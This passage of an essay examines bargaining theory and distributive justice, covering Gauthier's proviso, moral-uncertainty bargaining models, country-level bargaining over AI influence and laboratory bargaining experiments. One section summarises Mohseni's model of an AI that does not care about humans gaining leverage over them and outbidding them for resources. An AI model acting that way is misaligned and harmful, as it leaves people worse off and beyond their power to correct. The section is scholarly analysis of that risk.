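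The reply doesn't help with Buchanan's views on reform. Buchanan held that any change to people's rights needs the consent of everyone who holds them, which reformers may have to buy with compensation. Meadowcroft points out that abolishing slavery would then require the slaveowners' consent. In the example, the masters would refuse a deal that gave each side 15, because slavery gives them 16. They would need at least 16, so the freed slaves could get at most 14.

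Meadowcroft proposes repairing the theory with a right of exit. How much this would help the slaves depends on the earlier distinction between exit and impasse. If they remain enslaved during the talks but may leave for good, leaving is an outside option that guarantees them at least 10, and the masters get 20 and the slaves 10. If they can stop work as soon as the talks begin, the disagreement point becomes (10, 10) and each side gets 15.

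### The Lockean proviso

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected both Buchanan's starting point and John Harsanyi's, which was the threat point. Gauthier instead proposed a condition he called the proviso, which forbids people to better their own situation by worsening that of others. He took it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who said that anyone who takes something from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

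A person "worsens" the situation of others here by leaving them worse off than they would be if that person were absent. Gauthier allowed this only when people could not otherwise avoid a loss to themselves. A slaveowner violates the proviso, but a farmer who simply grows more than the neighbours does not.

The table below compares the three starting points. For Harsanyi's, suppose the masters could commit to burning the slaves' food if talks failed, which would leave the masters with 12 and the slaves with −6.

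| Starting point | Masters' and slaves' fallbacks | Outcome with an equal split of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Threats (Harsanyi) | 12 and −6 | 24 and 6 |
| Slavery (Buchanan) | 16 and 2 | 22 and 8 |
| No coercion (Gauthier) | 10 and 10 | 15 and 15 |

Gauthier's reason for the proviso was that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning's *Right Constraints?*). Lehning notes that rights are therefore the basis of agreement in Gauthier's theory, whereas in Buchanan's, people create rights by agreeing. In Gauthier's theory, then, the slaves have a claim to their 10 before bargaining starts, and the bargain can't justify the proviso.

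The proviso clearly rules out whipping slaves, but it is less clear about people who get in each other's way. If the flat next door were empty, each of the two musicians would play undisturbed every evening, but no schedule lets both of them do that. Matthew does not obviously violate the proviso by playing at the same time as Luke, because he would play anyway and gains nothing from Luke's discomfort. A starting point without coercion could therefore still include a lot of noise.

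### Minimax relative concession

Gauthier also needed a rule for dividing the surplus. In his account, each party first claims the most it could get without pushing the other below the starting point. Each then gives up part of its claim. If a party's starting payoff is u*, its claim is u# and it ends up with u, its relative concession is

(u# − u) / (u# − u*).

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets everything it claimed and 1 if it gains nothing from the deal. Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession selects the outcome that makes the largest such concession as small as possible.

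Starting from (10, 10), the masters and the slaves can each claim 20. If they settled on 18 for the masters and 12 for the slaves, the masters would concede a fifth of their possible gain and the slaves four fifths. At 15 each, both concede half, and any other division would make one side concede more. With two parties, equal relative concessions give each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so the rule gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

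The rule does not correct the starting point. If the parties start from slavery, the masters claim 28 and the slaves 14, and they settle at 22 and 8, where each side concedes half of its possible gain. In Gauthier's theory, therefore, only the proviso rules out a coercive starting point.

Binmore attacked the rule for relying on two meanings of "concession". Gauthier argued that no rational person would expect others to make a concession he would not make himself. Binmore found this plausible if "concession" means an action someone takes in similar circumstances, but saw no reason to apply it to an algebraic ratio. He also thought making claims was pointless, since each party can already work out what the other will claim.

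In 1984 the economist Hervé Moulin described a negotiation that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The parties bid probabilities, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the other party accepts, a referee holds a lottery that puts the deal into effect with the probability that the proposer bid and otherwise leaves everyone at the status quo. If the other party refuses, it makes a counter-proposal on the same terms. Binmore asked who would organise such a game, and why the players would obey its rules.

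None of this changes the figures in the example, because when the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide and only the starting point matters.

### What A would hold without coercing B

In the earlier example of 100 units of influence over an AI system, country A had a fallback of 60 and country B one of 10, so A got 75 and B got 25. Suppose these fallbacks assume that A would sabotage B's laboratories and bully other countries into not supplying them. If A built the system alone without doing either, it would hold 50 and B would keep 20. The surplus is still 30, but the split becomes 65/35. A loses ten units, half because its own fallback is lower and half because B's is higher.

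The proviso permits some hostile acts. If A refuses to sell its own chips to B, B is no worse off than if A had never existed, so A may bargain from a position in which it keeps them. But A violates the proviso if it stops a third country from selling chips to B, because B could have bought those chips if A had never existed.

The proviso lets A keep an advantage if A earned it honestly. If A would hold 90 and B 4 without harming anyone, A gets 93 of the 100 units. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's theory a partial theory of distributive justice because it covers only the gains from joint endeavours. People keep what they could have produced without interacting. Followers of Rawls, who regard talents and natural endowments as arbitrary too, have little reason to be satisfied with this.

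Unlike in the basic bargaining model, history now affects the split. Suppose A stole some of its designs from B, and without the theft A would hold 40 and B 30. The split becomes 55/45. But someone has to establish what would have happened without the theft, and two rival governments are unlikely to agree on that.

"Absent" is also hard to define for something like influence, which is partly relative. Either country might hold all 100 units if the other did not exist. The figures of 50 and 20 have to describe a world in which both countries exist and neither coerces the other. This baseline is more reasonable than literal absence, but choosing it requires more judgement than Gauthier's definition suggests.

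### Why would the masters accept it?

Binmore was uncomfortable with the idea that anyone can choose the starting point of a bargain, and thought that the circumstances of the negotiation should make it inevitable. Gauthier had dismissed threats as idle, arguing that rational people would not carry them out. Binmore replied that rational bargainers always reach an agreement and so never carry out their threats, but that what they agree on still depends on what would happen if they didn't agree. Masters who can go back to slavery will bargain with that option in mind, even if they are asked to imagine that they don't have it.

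In the example, the masters would lose from Gauthier's deal because it gives them 15 and slavery gives them 16. Even if the slaves could credibly refuse anything less than an equal split, self-interested masters would keep them enslaved.

Gauthier answered that the masters want willing service without the cost of guards. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep handing over 22 of the 30 units, because the coercion that made them agree is gone.

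Binmore's own analysis supports Gauthier. He considered managers and workers who agree on a more efficient way to run a firm and carry it out by gradually giving up old privileges. Each step changes their fallbacks, which are what the two sides would have if the deal collapsed, so either might demand new terms halfway through. Binmore showed that under the Nash solution the original terms survive only if the fallbacks move in a straight line towards the agreed outcome. For the masters and slaves, the gap between the fallbacks must therefore stay at 14. Freeing the slaves reduces it to zero, and a new negotiation would then give each side 15, so the masters can keep their 22 only if they retain the means to enslave people again.

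This is a good argument that the 22/8 deal won't last without coercion, but it doesn't show that the masters should accept 15. If they foresee the renegotiation, they will compare the 15 they would end up with to the 16 they get from slavery, and they will never free the slaves. Suppose, however, that revolts took another 2 units from the masters, leaving them only 14 under slavery. Freeing the slaves on equal terms would then be better for the masters, even if they didn't care about justice.

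Gauthier also argued that rational people would be disposed to keep only agreements that are nearly fair, a disposition he called narrow compliance. People known to have it would refuse bad deals, so others would have to offer them better ones. Slaves who refuse, however, get 2 instead of 8. Binmore objected more generally that a disposition to keep agreements needs a mechanism to enforce it, and that without one people can only make self-enforcing agreements. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) proposes a new definition of narrow compliance to address a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had found in Gauthier's.

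Unlike the masters, Country A would get more under the proviso (65 units) than it could by building alone and coercing B (60 units). If B could credibly refuse anything worse than 65/35, A would do better to sign than to walk away. A still has no selfish reason to give up the other ten units unless B holds firm. But because A gains from the fair deal, a fair starting point seems much more likely to hold here than on the plantation.

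### Mutual advantage or impartiality

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry contrasted two ideas that social contract theories often mix together. Under justice as mutual advantage, the rules leave everyone better off than they would be without an agreement, and people follow them out of self-interest. Under justice as impartiality, people could reasonably accept the rules whatever their bargaining power, and they follow them because they want to be able to justify their conduct to others.

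The proviso fits poorly with both self-interest and impartiality. A master who cares only about his own advantage wants to improve on the 16 he gets with slaves, and has no interest in the 10 he would have had without them. A master who sets slavery aside because it is wrong has already accepted some impartial standard. One can then ask why that standard should exclude advantages gained by force but allow those gained by luck, since nobody chooses to be born weak or on poor land.

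Gauthier's defenders can say that force and luck differ morally. A slaveowner makes the slaves worse off than they would be without him, and a lucky farmer makes no one worse off in this way. This seems right, and one can accept it without believing luck justifies every inequality. But it is a moral reason for the proviso, and Gauthier had hoped to derive morality from rational self-interest. The proviso is more convincing as a moral premise about coercion than as a conclusion about what rational egoists would do.

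Binmore acknowledged that if people are self-interested, a morality that works by mutual consent can't move a society away from an efficient outcome, because at least one person would lose from the change and refuse. Once the masters have 22 and the slaves 8, no appeal to mutual advantage can bring them to 15 each. He also doubted that a society is stable when many of its people lack basic necessities, since those people may have the power to change that.

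### Whips or fertile land

Suppose that the payoffs of 16 and 2 had nothing to do with slavery. One group happens to live on fertile land and the other on barren land, they have never harmed each other, and together they could produce 30. The Nash solution again gives 22 and 8, since it doesn't depend on how the payoffs came about. To apply the proviso, however, we have to know whether the payoffs come from differences in land or from coercion.

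In *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986), the economist John Roemer complained about such omissions more generally. Judgements about justice depend on who owns what, what people need and which rights they have, but bargaining theory reduces all of this to a set of payoffs. Gauthier restores some of the information when he sets the starting point, but his rule for dividing the surplus ignores the rest. It treats a party that needs its next unit for medicine the same as one that would spend it on wine, if the payoffs are the same.

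Binmore defended ignoring other information when no outsider sets the rules of the bargaining. Negotiators could use facts about goods only by limiting themselves to oddly shaped demands, and he saw no reason why they would. He also described how, if those facts are included by restating conditions like Nash's for physical goods, the solution becomes the outcome of trading at market-clearing prices. That outcome still depends on a starting point, which is now what each person owned before trading.

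His defence works when the theory is used to forecast, as Binmore used it, but it doesn't answer Roemer, who was writing about justice. Anyone who wants to recommend 65/35 to two countries has to explain how the countries came to hold 50 and 20.

### A floor of basic needs

A more modest correction guarantees the weaker party a minimum and lets bargaining power determine only what each party gets beyond it. Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, argues that the ordinary Nash solution can't secure stable cooperation when people deal with each other repeatedly, because people have an interest in continuing to cooperate only if they reach a minimum standard of living. Moehler therefore brings everyone up to that minimum before applying the Nash solution.

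If the minimum is 5, bargaining between the masters and slaves starts from (16, 5) and ends with 20.5 for the masters and 9.5 for the slaves. Compared with the ordinary Nash solution, the minimum raises the slaves' fallback by 3 and their share by 1.5, but they still get less than the 10 they would have had alone. Between the countries, a minimum of 20 for B would give a 70/30 split. B's fallback is then the same as under the proviso, but A gets five units more, because under Moehler's principle A keeps the 60 it could get through coercion.

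The floor does not apply if both parties are below the minimum and the surplus is too small to lift both of them to it. Moehler then uses the ordinary Nash solution, so basic needs lose their priority when resources are scarcest.

Moehler goes further and argues that rational people in Rawls's original position would choose this principle, although Rawls rejected threat advantage as a basis for justice. Moehler's more persuasive argument is the practical one that the strong have a selfish reason to provide the floor as long as they need the weak to keep cooperating.

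### Humans bargaining with AI

A strong party that doesn't need the weak one has no such reason, and Gauthier's case for the proviso weakens too, because it relies on the prospect of cooperation. Mohseni considers this problem for humans and far more capable AI systems. He treats all the AI systems as one party that behaves as if it had goals, and makes no claim about their inner states.

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans had all of it. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans now need less to be as well off as before. If productivity rises fourfold, they need a quarter of the unit.

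Without human labour and institutions, the AI would produce only a fraction θ of its full output. An AI that doesn't care about humans will therefore never give them more than 1 − θ of the resources, since beyond that point it would do better alone. If θ is 0.8, humans can get at most a fifth, and no deal that the AI would accept makes them as well off as they were before. This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because doubling its capability doubles its output both with and without humans.

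Humans can lose out even while the AI still depends on them heavily. Suppose that θ is 0.5, and that the AI has to leave humans a tenth of the resources to keep their labour and institutions going. Any human share between 25 and 50 per cent would then make both sides better off than without each other. But if the AI has nearly all the bargaining weight, humans get little more than a tenth. In Mohseni's payoff function, this is worth about 0.33 to them, compared with 0.63 before AI. If a breakdown would halve their pre-AI payoff to about 0.32, they accept a peaceful and efficient deal that leaves them with roughly half of what they used to have.

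Humans also have leverage because they could damage the AI if talks failed. Once the AI needs nothing from them, this threat would work only if the damage exceeded the share humans need, which here is a quarter of everything the AI could produce. The proviso would presumably permit the threat if humans made it only to avoid being pushed below their baseline. But as the AI becomes more productive, the same damage amounts to a smaller fraction of its output.

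Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will need humans less as it becomes more capable, and notes that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. Some precedents are discouraging. For example, most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

One objection is that an AI with no use for humans could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then keep what they had. But the AI could instead outbid them for land, energy and materials, and they could lose a great deal without any violence. It is unclear whether the proviso forbids this. People who can no longer afford land are worse off than they would be without the AI, yet nobody has threatened them, and ordinary market competition also drives up prices.

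Another objection is that the law could protect humans. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce the law. If humans no longer have any leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI system that cares about them or a constraint inside the AI. This resembles Binmore's complaint about Gauthier, that a commitment without an enforcement mechanism explains nothing.

### Which humans keep leverage

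So far the model has treated humanity as a single party, but the AI may depend on some people much more than on others. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input.

The same thing can happen on the plantation if there are two groups of slaves and the masters need only one of them to produce the 30 units. Each group would rather accept slightly more than 2 than remain enslaved, so competition drives the working group's share down to about 2 and the masters keep 28. Starting from the no-coercion baseline, each group will accept no less than 10, but competition prevents it from getting more, so the masters keep 20. A fair starting point therefore protects a replaceable group from loss without giving it any of the surplus. If the two groups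 bargain as one, they get 25 between them, or 12.5 each, and the masters get 15.

Whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips or data centres, likewise has leverage over it. In Mohseni's example, a small elite controls such a chokepoint and stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI cares nothing for humans. To stay above the baseline, the rest of the population, which has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, needs the AI to care about it a great deal, and much earlier. Average human welfare can then be above the baseline while most people are below it.

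Mohseni argues that control of computing is a question of who benefits as well as of safety. Limiting access to chips may preserve some human leverage over AI, but the governments that impose the limits will hold that leverage. Whether everyone else gains depends on how those governments treat people whose labour they may no longer need. Mohseni notes that states that don't need to tax their citizens already tend to be less accountable to them.

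## Moral theories bargaining inside one mind

Gauthier's proviso against coercion uses moral argument to set the starting point of a bargain. Philosophers have also had to choose a starting point in work on moral uncertainty, where nobody can coerce anybody. One proposal is that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should act as if the theories she finds credible were bargaining over what she does. Nothing actually happens when moral theories fail to agree, so anyone who uses this model has to choose the disagreement point. The model is therefore a useful test of how much a normative baseline can settle when power doesn't interfere.

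### Theories as delegates

The obvious response to moral uncertainty, following the theory one finds most credible, can lead someone to act on a theory she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose a woman gives utilitarianism 90 per cent credence, divided equally among ten versions of it, and gives egoism the other 10 per cent. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent, so she would follow egoism despite being 90 per cent sure that it is wrong.

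The most popular alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. She scores each option under each theory by the strength of the moral reasons for it, averages the scores weighted by her credence in each theory, and picks the option with the highest average. This requires a common scale for very different theories, and it lets a theory she finds very unlikely decide the choice if its stakes are large enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. She might still have to devote her life to insects, because about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time.

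Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate before they vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to strike deals with small minorities, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

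In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her favourite theory, which has 40 per cent of her credence, counts only human welfare and favours the pie. Eating pork is wrong on all the other theories she finds credible, and eating clams is wrong on one of them, which has 10 per cent. No delegate would strongly object to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on it.

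Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash solution instead of a vote, and set each theory's bargaining weight to the person's credence in it. They don't need a common scale for the theories' scores, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten does not change the Nash solution.

### Candidates for the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider these disagreement points:

- **The anti-utopia point.** Each theory gets the lowest score that any option has on that theory. One option may be the worst on one theory and a different option the worst on another, so there may be no way to bring about this combination of scores. One can look for the lowest scores among all the options or only among the efficient ones.
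- **The random dictator.** A lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the person's credences, and she does whatever is best on that theory. The disagreement payoffs are the average scores that this lottery would produce.
- **An external default.** This is an outcome that the list of options doesn't determine, such as what would happen if she did nothing.

They see the task as finding a disagreement point that makes the whole theory give satisfactory answers, not discovering which of these is the true one. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it limits what the theory can justify. Someone who chose a disagreement point because it leads to sensible compromises can't then defend a compromise by saying that it follows from that disagreement point.

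### A hopeless grant application

One of their examples does give a reason for choosing between the candidates. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans, and the applications have these scores:

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to the poor | 10 | 10 |
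| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiment, because each of the other projects is at least as good on both theories. It seems clear that Abdullah should choose as if its application had never arrived.

Suppose he has equal credence in the two theories. Without the rat experiment, the lowest scores are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease improves on them by 5 and 9, for a product of 45, and no other project or mixture of projects does better. If the rat experiment counts, the lowest scores become −50 and 0. The product is then 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash transfers, so the money goes to cash transfers.

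The hopeless application works much like a threat. It makes failure to agree far worse on the all-species theory, so that theory's representative settles for less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore see a reason to take the lowest scores only from the efficient options, which keeps the starting point at (10, 0). The starting points given by the random dictator and an external default also stay the same.

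Their remedy doesn't help when an extreme option is efficient. Suppose the fourth application is a plan to turn hospitals into animal sanctuaries, with scores of 21 and −30. The plan is efficient because nothing else scores as high on the all-species theory. The lowest scores are now 10 and −30, and the Nash solution moves from disease eradication to the vegan leaflets. Abdullah still rejects the new plan, but its presence has changed what he funds. Nash's condition about irrelevant alternatives doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed.

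### When the default outweighs credence

The choice of starting point can also matter more than what the person believes. James, another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, has a fixed budget to divide between poverty relief and animal welfare. Suppose he has 75 per cent credence in a theory on which only the money for poverty does any good and 25 per cent in one on which only the money for animals does, and that each extra pound does as much good as the last. Giving everything to poverty then scores (1, 0), giving everything to animals scores (0, 1), and the other possible splits lie on a straight line between these points.

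The anti-utopia point is (0, 0). The Nash solution then maximises x^0.75 (1 − x)^0.25, where x is the share for poverty, which gives 0.75 to poverty and 0.25 to animals. Using the random dictator as the disagreement point gives the same split, because the lottery's average scores are already 0.75 and 0.25 and leave no surplus to divide.

Now suppose that James has a standing order that, if he makes no decision, sends half of the money to an animal charity and leaves the rest unused. The starting point is then (0, 0.5), and only the remaining half is open to bargaining. Poverty gets three quarters of that half.

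| Disagreement point | Share for poverty | Share for animals |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia (0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Random dictator (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Standing order for animals (0, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Standing order for poverty (0.5, 0) | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The theory that James thinks is three times as likely gets the smaller share. Even if his credence in it rose to 99 per cent, poverty would get only 49.5 per cent of the money. It is hard to see why an old instruction to a bank should have so much influence on what he ought to do.

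With a more extreme default, a theory with very little credence can get everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this happens if the default is terrible on the likely theory and nearly ideal on the unlikely one. For example, if the default scored −10 on the poverty theory and 0.95 on the animal theory, all the money would go to animals even at 99 per cent credence in the poverty theory. Bargaining therefore resists domination by improbable theories only if the disagreement point is suitable.

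The anti-utopia point and the random dictator also have problems. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a banker who has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. Suppose that the health theory is averse to risk, so that giving health a fraction h of her money has a value of the square root of h, while the other theory is neutral about risk. The random dictator gives health either all of the money or none. Health's representative would accept 36 per cent for certain to avoid that gamble, and the Nash solution gives health only about half of the money. With the anti-utopia point, health gets even less, 43 per cent. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share here, and I agree.

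### The moral marketplace

Lloyd's remedy gives each theory property instead of a chance of winning. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops this into the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the person's resources proportional to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or sign contracts with each other. The disagreement point is what happens if they sign no contracts and each spends her share on whatever is best according to her theory.

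Credence thus determines the starting point. Kaczmarek and colleagues then divide any gains from a contract using the ordinary Nash solution with equal weights. In the banker's case there is nothing to trade, so 60 per cent of the money goes to health and 40 per cent to future generations, whatever either theory implies about risk.

Contracts matter when the representatives would otherwise work against each other. In an example called Procreation, Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in two theories. On total utilitarianism, it is good to create happy people. On anti-natalism, it is gravely wrong to create anyone. Jane can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If she gives them fractions f, c and m of her money, the scores are

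total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

Without a contract, half of the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, so the two programmes cancel out and both scores are 0. If the representatives agree to spend everything on bed nets, both scores are 3. No other contract gives a larger product of the two scores, because they never add up to more than 6. Jane should therefore give everything to malaria prevention, although on each theory another charity would be better.

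The answer changes if Jane has unequal credences, such as 75 per cent in total utilitarianism. That theory's representative can then outspend the other and reach a score of 5 without any contract, so the representative would refuse to put everything into bed nets. Under the same method, about 45 per cent of the money goes to fertility and 55 per cent to bed nets. This seems a sensible compromise, and both representatives still gain by not funding opposing programmes.

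However, proportional ownership does not remove threat advantage. If credences are equal again but fertility spending is only half as bad on anti-natalism as before, its term in the anti-natalist score becomes −5f. Without a contract, total utilitarianism still scores 0, but anti-natalism now scores 2.5. The Nash solution then gives about 8 per cent of the money to contraception and 92 per cent to bed nets. The anti-natalist representative gets better terms because she minds the stalemate less, just as Matthew minded the noise less than Luke. Gauthier's proviso would not obviously help, since each representative regards the other's programme as harmful.

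One can also ask why credence should confer ownership. Kaczmarek and colleagues want to explain the common intuition that a person who is unsure where to give should split her donations in proportion to her credences. But when there is nothing to trade, their theory gives this result because they assumed it as the starting point. Lloyd defends this by arguing that giving each theory a fair share follows from the idea of a market, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave the starting point open. This makes the starting point less arbitrary, but only for someone who already thinks a market is the right model.

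### Indivisible and combined choices

Some moral choices can't be split like a budget. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in that representative's theory. The winner decides, subject to any contracts, so the disagreement point is in effect a random dictator again.

In one example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one shaft of a flooding mine and 20 canaries in the other. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The person deciding has equal credence in two theories. The first counts all these animals equally, and the second counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A lottery giving each theory's representative an even chance of choosing would produce an average score of 15 by the first theory's count and 7.5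 by the second's. Blocking neither shaft scores 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to it before the draw.

If the theories can't agree, the person may have to act on the result of a lottery. Someone with 10 per cent credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. They suggest that she could instead do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, which here means not pushing.

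Results also depend on how many decisions the representatives negotiate at once. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a budget either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. The scores are, in that order:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
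|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the two decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, and the average score is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she lets two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both. Each representative gives way on the issue that matters less on that representative's theory.

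Combining decisions is clearly better here, but nobody can negotiate a lifetime of choices at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worried that any narrower grouping would be arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now, which would let Jenny consider both choices together. This seems a good answer in her case, but in other cases it will be less clear what a person can decide on.

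Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because of the problem of grouping. Their published 2024 paper is more favourable to bargaining. In the passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness.

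### From theories to states

According to *Moral Uncertainty*, a section of an AI safety textbook, AI systems could simulate a moral parliament whose members represent important moral views or stakeholders. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial agreement on ethics, combined with some kind of trade or compromise, as the most likely route to a mostly great future.

The disagreement points have rough counterparts when the stakeholders are countries. Each country could start with influence proportional to its population, which takes the place of credence. Alternatively, every country could start with an equal share, or the status quo could be the external default.

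Return to countries A and B and their 100 units of influence. Suppose that B has four times A's population. Suppose also that under the status quo each country would keep the AI systems it has now and build nothing more, which is worth 45 units to A and 15 to B. With an equal split of the surplus, the results are:

| Starting point | Fallbacks of A and B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 20 and 80 | 20/80 |
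| Equal shares | 50 and 50 | 50/50 |
| Status quo | 45 and 15 | 65/35 |

Population shares and equal shares each allocate all 100 units, so anyone who argues for either starting point is in effect arguing for the final division.

The larger difference is that states can leave the bargain. The total utilitarian representative can't leave Jane's mind and spend the savings elsewhere, and Jane carries out the bargain even if a representative would prefer a different starting point. Country A can leave and get 60 units by building alone. It would therefore reject the starting points that give it 20 or 50 units, and has a selfish reason to accept only the one that gives it 65, which already reflects its lead.

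Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a similar danger within one mind, where the representative of a theory with most of the credence might overpower the others. He replies that this representative would usually hold back, because the others are entitled to a share of the person's future time and money and could refuse to cooperate later. Between states, A has this reason to hold back only if B will later have something A wants, and B might not if going alone gave A a decisive strategic advantage.

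States also can't bargain from a fictional starting point. Newberry and Ord's delegates negotiate as though a lottery will decide the outcome. It won't, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates never find out. They accept that members of a real parliament would notice the deception over time. A's negotiators likewise know that A gets 60 units if talks fail, even if everyone has agreed to talk as if it would get 50. A fairer starting point will hold between the two countries only if A is willing to give up part of its advantage or would get less than 60 by leaving.

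## Laboratory bargains with unequal fallbacks

Since the early 1980s, economists have tested how much of a bargaining advantage people are willing to give up. They give one of two people a better fallback and let them divide a sum of money. Under the standard formula, an extra pound in one party's fallback should raise that party's share by 50 pence and lower the other's by the same amount.

### Controllers chosen by a coin flip

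In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published an experiment testing whether people reach efficient deals no matter who holds the right to decide. Students bargained face to face, and a coin flip made one of them the controller, who could choose a row from a payoff chart without the other's consent. In one chart, student B's best row paid B $12 and A nothing, while another row paid the two of them $14 in total. They could sign an agreement to divide that $14 however they liked. When B was the controller, B's fallback was $12 and A's was $0, so an equal split of the $2 surplus would have given B $13 and A $1.

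In a review of law and economics experiments, McAdams (1998) reports that 23 of the 24 pairs in this condition chose the row with the largest total. But over half of the study's 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an even split. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) add that all 12 pairs split the $14 evenly where the controller could have taken $12 alone. Each of those controllers got $5 less than they would have by refusing to bargain.

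This generosity may owe a lot to the setting. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) caution against generalising from the result because the students sat in the same room and had to sign a joint record. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee ran a similar experiment in 1985 and found that generosity was fragile. According to McAdams, 9 of 15 pairs divided the money generously when cooperation added $1, but only 1 of 9 did when it added $2. Some students first practised under a rule that required both players' consent, and when they later became controllers, 13 of 17 got at least what they could have taken alone. The samples are small, but they suggest that some of the original controllers had not fully understood the value of their position.

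### Telling people they have earned it

Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that the coin flip had made an even split seem fair. In 1985 they chose some controllers by a coin flip and others by a game of Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. They told some of the winners in each group that they had "earned" the right to be controller. Nearly even splits made up 61 per cent of bargains when the winners were not told this, 50 per cent when coin-flip winners were told it, and 32 per cent when Nim winners were told it.

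The statement had a clearer effect than the contest, whose effect was only weakly significant. So people may press an advantage because someone in authority has called it earned, even if they got it by luck. It is less clear how far the Nim winners pressed theirs, because accounts of their average take differ. Hoffman and colleagues put it at $12.52, slightly more than the $12 fallback, while Anbarci and Feltovich describe it as below the fallback.

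Later work on earned roles mostly used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. The fallbacks are equal, and the proposer's advantage comes from making the only offer. Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to students who scored well on a current events quiz and told them they had earned it. When the task was described as dividing $10, these students offered significantly less than proposers chosen at random. When the same task was described as a sale, the quiz made no significant difference to offers.

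*The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* casts doubt on even this result. Its three experiments, with more than 1,250 participants, did not replicate the effect of earning the role. The original comparisons involved only a few dozen pairs, so the newer evidence should probably count for more, at least in the ultimatum game.

Legal rules can create a sense of entitlement too. Stewart Schwab (1988) had students negotiate 108 labour contracts, with part of their course grade at stake. In some negotiations, the company could move work to a non-union plant unless the contract prohibited it. In others, it could do so only if the contract allowed it. Economic theory gives no reason to expect this default to affect how the parties divided the gains, since they were free to change it. Yet when the default favoured the union, the union side got better contracts overall and management did worse.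 The students acted as though they had to buy the right from whoever held it at the start.

### Pence per pound

Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers always had a very large advantage, so their results can't show how the split changes as a fallback gradually improves. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, measured this by randomly drawing each player's fallback in every round, from 5 to 45 per cent of the sum. Both players knew both fallbacks.

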